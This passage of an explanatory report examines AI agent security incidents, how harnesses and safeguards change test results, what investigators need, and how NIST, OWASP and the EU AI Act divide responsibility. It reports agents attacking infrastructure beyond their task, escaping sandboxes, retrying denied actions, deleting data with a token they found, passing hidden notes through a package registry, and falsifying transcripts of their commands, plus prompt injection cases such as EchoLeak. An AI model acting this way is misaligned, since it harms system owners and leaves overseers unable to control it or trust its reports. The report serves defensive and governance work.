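Criminals still seem to value commercial access. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports Google's finding that underground prices for stolen AI accounts and developer credentials more than doubled in 2026. Criminals would have little reason to pay more if free models were good enough for everything, though convenience and the cost of hardware may explain part of the demand. Running a large model takes powerful computers, which somebody may notice. In one case Google describes, an intruder set up AI services in a victim's cloud account, where the victim could in principle have seen the extra use.

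Limits on the target's side work whichever model the attacker uses. The attacks in Anthropic's 2026 report were fast, but they relied on familiar weaknesses such as stolen credentials, phishing and outdated software. In one, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A token with narrower permissions could have slowed or stopped them. Similarly, a firm that phones its supplier before paying into a new bank account can catch a fraudster's letter without knowing whether an AI wrote it.

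## Which system is evaluated, and who answers for it

A test of an agent measures the model together with everything around it. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, prompt injection often succeeded when the model operated a graphical interface, less often with extra safeguards, and never in a constrained coding environment.

A firm that buys an agent needs to know which system was tested. If the agent causes harm, people will ask who was responsible for the part that failed, and governments are still working out how to answer that.

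### The same models with product safeguards

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI compared the short, generic system prompts it uses for research models with the harness and system prompt of a finished product. In preliminary experiments, using the product's harness and prompt can reduce the rate more than 100-fold.

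That is a very large effect, but "can drop" suggests a best case. OpenAI published the ratio without the underlying rates, so the fall could have been from 50% to 0.5% or from 1% to 0.01%. OpenAI also names Codex as the product in its technical report but ChatGPT in its summary. The harness and the prompt changed together, so the result doesn't show which of them made the difference. A firm that puts its own harness around an OpenAI model would have neither OpenAI's harness nor its prompt.

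Anthropic ran its product safeguards on the records of three of its four incidents, leaving out the one it discovered last. Its cyber classifiers, which stop customers from using Claude for hacking, would have blocked all three. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, before the agent did anything wrong, probably because the instructions described an offensive security exercise. Anthropic therefore also scored the agents' actions without the instructions. Each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in every record, many of them before the agent reached the internet, and a single flag is enough to end a session.

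Claude Code's auto mode would have stopped two of the three incidents, in Anthropic's judgement.

| Model in the incident | Actions auto mode would have denied | What the model did after a denial, in a few replays |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Often tried something similar, which auto mode denied again |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Usually stopped attacking the real company but kept gathering information |
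| Internal research model | 7% | Rarely continued the attack |

The low figure for the research model may come from an exception in auto mode's instructions to the classifier, which allow intended capture-the-flag activity. This attack looked like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise.

These results give some reassurance to customers, who get the safeguards by default. The results are much less useful to a laboratory, because Anthropic leaves both safeguards off in security tests, where they would flag too much of the work.

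### Why these tests are weaker than planned trials

Both companies ran their tests after they knew how each incident had ended. For its review of past training and test runs, OpenAI used what it had learned from the investigation to make its monitor better at finding the same kinds of behaviour. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents, but it built them to detect sandbox escapes. A monitor designed around known failures should do well on those failures but may still miss later ones.

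A recorded run also doesn't show how the model would have reacted to a safeguard. If auto mode had denied one of Mythos 5's actions, the rest of the run would have gone differently, so a 66% denial rate doesn't mean a 66% chance of preventing harm. Anthropic partly addressed this with replays, but ran too few to estimate how often Mythos 5 would have got around a denial.

Records of attacks also don't measure false alarms. A classifier that blocked every action would be useless in an office, yet it would score perfectly on all three incidents.

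In a trial planned in advance, the developer would first write down the configuration, the number of runs and the definition of failure. It would then run the same tasks with and without the safeguard, include ordinary work to count false alarms, and publish every result. Anthropic's Siren experiments came closer to this because they compared the same kinds of scenario with and without added rules.

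The outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, did not check the claimed 100-fold reduction either. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their remit. A large reduction is still plausible, because a firm note from the operator was enough to stop Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's replays. Measuring the size of the reduction would require a proper trial.

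### What a test report has to specify

To interpret a result, a reader needs at least seven details about the system that produced it.

| Detail | What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, including any special training | In Anthropic's simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, Opus 4.8 never attacked, but a variant trained to exploit flawed tests did so in 38% of runs |
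| Prompt | The system prompt, the task and any stated limits | Anthropic's prompts never said which systems were in scope |
| Tools | Each tool's version and the operations it allows | OpenAI's agents used a tool for installing packages to leave each other notes |
| Credentials | What each one permits and how the agent got it | A token created to manage PocketOS's web domains could also delete its data |
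| Network access | Every route out, including routes through other services | OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but the registry did |
| Safeguards | Which ones were on, and with what settings | OpenAI's product harness and prompt may change the result 100-fold |
| Time allowed | Hours, actions or tokens, and the number of attempts | OpenAI let some agents reason far longer than its products do, and those agents used the message board more |

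Whoever writes the report should measure network access instead of copying it from the design. Anthropic would have reported in good faith that its agents had no internet connection.

An evaluation can mislead when the model is tested with different safeguards from those it will have in use. Testing the model without safeguards makes the finished product look worse than it is, while testing the finished product may reassure a firm that plans to use the model without them.

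A developer may have good reasons to keep a system prompt or a monitor's settings secret, since attackers could study them. The developer could still share them with an outside evaluator and publish a version number so that readers can tell whether two results came from the same configuration.

### What an investigator needs

After an incident, the investigator has to reconstruct a configuration that may not have been written down. Ezell and colleagues divide the necessary information into activity logs, system documentation, and information about the system's tools.

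The activity logs should cover each component separately, including the filters and the code that passes text to the model. A log of only the model's output could show the office assistant asking to open a contract, but not whether a filter had examined the email that led to the request. Investigators also need the system's exact version, a history of changes to the model and the harness, and settings such as the random seed, which help them repeat the run. For each tool, they need to know how the agent gained access, what it tried to do, and the tool's state before and after.

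In the EchoLeak case, Ezell and colleagues point out that the public information doesn't show whether Copilot failed to detect that the hidden instructions were hostile, or detected this and followed them anyway. Better detection might help only in the first case. The model's written reasoning could help show which happened, although it doesn't always reflect what produced the action.

Much of this material is private, so they recommend a short public report and fuller records that the developer keeps and shares with investigators on request. It is difficult to decide how long to keep those records. When they wrote, Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some approved customers could arrange for no storage. A poisoned note in an assistant's memory might take effect after the record of the email that planted it had been deleted. In August, Anthropic could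 still find an incident from its own January tests because it had kept the transcripts.

The agent shouldn't be able to alter the record. In roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an OpenAI agent had made it look as though it had run a different command. All the cases they saw were small, and OpenAI found little evidence that agents were trying to fool human reviewers as well as the automated scorer. But an investigator who relied only on those transcripts would sometimes have been wrong about what happened.

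In July 2026, METR proposed questions for outside investigators to answer after such incidents and outlined the access they might need. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR suggests that the most thorough investigations could include experiments that remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. Only the developer could enable these experiments, but a firm or a tool operator could supply most of what Ezell and colleagues ask for about tools.

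### The authorisation boundary in US government practice

US federal agencies had to decide what belongs to a system long before language model agents existed. Under NIST's Risk Management Framework (SP 800-37), a named senior official must accept the risk of a system before an agency operates it. The authorisation boundary contains every component covered by that official's decision and excludes connected systems that are authorised separately.

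If an agency used the office assistant, the boundary might contain the harness, its memory, the sandbox and the settings. The mail system would probably be outside the boundary, with its own official and authorisation. A model running on its developer's computers would be an external service. The agency can't apply its own controls there, but its official still has to decide whether the risk of using the service is acceptable.

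SP 800-37 advises against drawing a system's boundary too broadly, which makes the risks unwieldy to manage, or too narrowly, which increases the number of systems that need separate management and so raises the cost. It suggests grouping components that share a purpose and are under the same direct management.

This approach is useful for agents because a particular person answers for the decision, and a significant change to the system can require a new decision. If the developer replaces the model with a newer version, the official should ask whether the old test results still apply. The approach works less well for an agent whose access changes during a task. An official can approve a list of connections, but PocketOS's agent made a new one when it found a token in a file.

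### NIST and OWASP on agents

Since an executive order of 29 September 2026, federal agencies, including NIST, have had to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". The term in the title of a newer NIST document therefore doesn't indicate how capable a system is.

The work closest to the authorisation boundary is unfinished. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes a project to adapt the government's general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI. NIST plans one set of controls for single agents and another for systems of several agents. As of the October 2026 update, both sets were still proposals, and the only available outline was for predictive AI, a different kind of system.

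Guidance on incidents is further along. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) sets out ten practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. One is to verify and strengthen containment before resuming work after an incident, which OpenAI had not fully done when it resumed its tests in July. Others cover notifying affected parties and the government. The practices are voluntary, though Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls them the US government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes during model tests.

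The three agencies define an agent system as at least one model plus the software that gives it tools, possibly with subagents and software to coordinate them. Under that definition, OpenAI's agents would count as many separate systems, because no coordinating software was meant to connect them. The definition of an incident is broader, covering significant actions by "one or more" agents that break the operator's explicit or implicit limits without an instruction from the operator or an attacker. The inclusion of implicit limits matters because AISI's and Anthropic's prompts omitted so much. An action that results from prompt injection would not count as an incident, since an attacker instructed it.

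NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people. The report lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work for NIST. NIST also launched a standards programme for agents in February, as SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) reports. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft vocabulary of attacks on agents, with comments open until 18 December.

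The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Its entries are:

1. Hijacking of the agent's goal
2. Misuse of tools
3. Abuse of identity and privilege
4. Weaknesses in the supply chain
5. Unexpected code execution
6. Poisoning of memory and context
7. Insecure communication between agents
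8. Cascading failures
9. Exploitation of people's trust in agents
10. Rogue agents

Most of the risks on this list concern the connections between a model and something else, so a firm that tested only the model would miss them. The altered mail package postmark-mcp belongs under the fourth risk, and the notes in OpenAI's registry belong under the seventh. The list can help an engineer decide what to examine, but it doesn't assign each risk to a party.

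### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties to parties such as providers and deployers. It has no separate category for agents, so an agent falls under the Act's general rules for models and systems. Under the Act, a model becomes part of a system only when somebody adds other components, such as a user interface. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under the provider's own name. The deployer uses the system professionally.

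| Party in the invoice example | Role | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Provider of a general-purpose model | Give technical information to companies that build on the model; for the most powerful models, also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents |
| Vendor of the assistant | Provider of a system | If the system is high-risk: manage risks, design it for logging and human oversight, and report serious incidents |
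| The firm | Deployer | If the system is high-risk: follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Operator of the mail tool | Supplier to the system's provider | If the system is high-risk: agree in writing what information and technical access the provider will get |

The duties for model providers have applied since August 2025, although providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market then. The European Commission has been able to fine those providers since August 2026. Under the Act's original text, most duties for high-risk systems were to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A firm should check the Act's current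 consolidated text before relying on these high-risk dates.

The high-risk duties would probably not cover the office assistant, because handling invoices isn't one of the listed uses. Ranking job applicants is a listed use, so if the firm started using the assistant for that, against the vendor's stated purpose, the firm could become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the vendor's duties.

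The Act deals with tools run by others most clearly in its rule on suppliers. The rule exempts suppliers that offer a tool to the public under a free and open-source licence from making the written agreement. Many MCP servers are open-source, so an agent's provider may depend on a tool whose author has no obligations to that provider under this rule.

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines explain when a company that modifies a model becomes responsible as its provider. The main test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Adding tools, a memory or a new system prompt involves no training, so it wouldn't meet this test. Yet OpenAI's figure suggests that a harness and a prompt can change an agent's behaviour enormously. A voluntary code of practice partly makes up for this by asking model providers to test their models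 with tools and surrounding software like those they expect in use.

### Wide and narrow boundaries

The argument for a wide boundary is that narrow ones leave gaps in responsibility. For example, Anthropic and Irregular had a misunderstanding about internet access. If one of them had been responsible for the whole test, including its connections, it would have had a clear reason to check them. Anthropic has since set requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without cyber safeguards, which they must meet before they start.

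The case for a narrow boundary is that holding parties responsible for what they can't control achieves little. The firm can't inspect the model's training or the supplier's agent, and the mail provider can't tell whether a stranger influenced a message. The AI Act reflects this by requiring deployers to keep only the logs under their control. Dividing responsibility by control can also help identify the right remedy. JFrog, which made the registry software that OpenAI used, could repair the vulnerabilities in it, but only OpenAI could decide whether thousands of sandboxes should share one registry with an internet connection.

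This division of responsibility fails when the danger comes from a combination of choices that no single party made. PocketOS left a powerful token in a file, Railway made such tokens easy to create and carried out deletions immediately, and the agent used the token to delete data. Each company could reasonably say that the other could have prevented the loss.

SP 800-37 offers a workable compromise in which each party answers for the components it controls, and the official who puts the system into operation also answers for deciding to connect it to the others. In the case of the office assistant, someone at the firm would be responsible for knowing that the accounting software accepts approvals by email, even though another company wrote the software and a third runs the mail.
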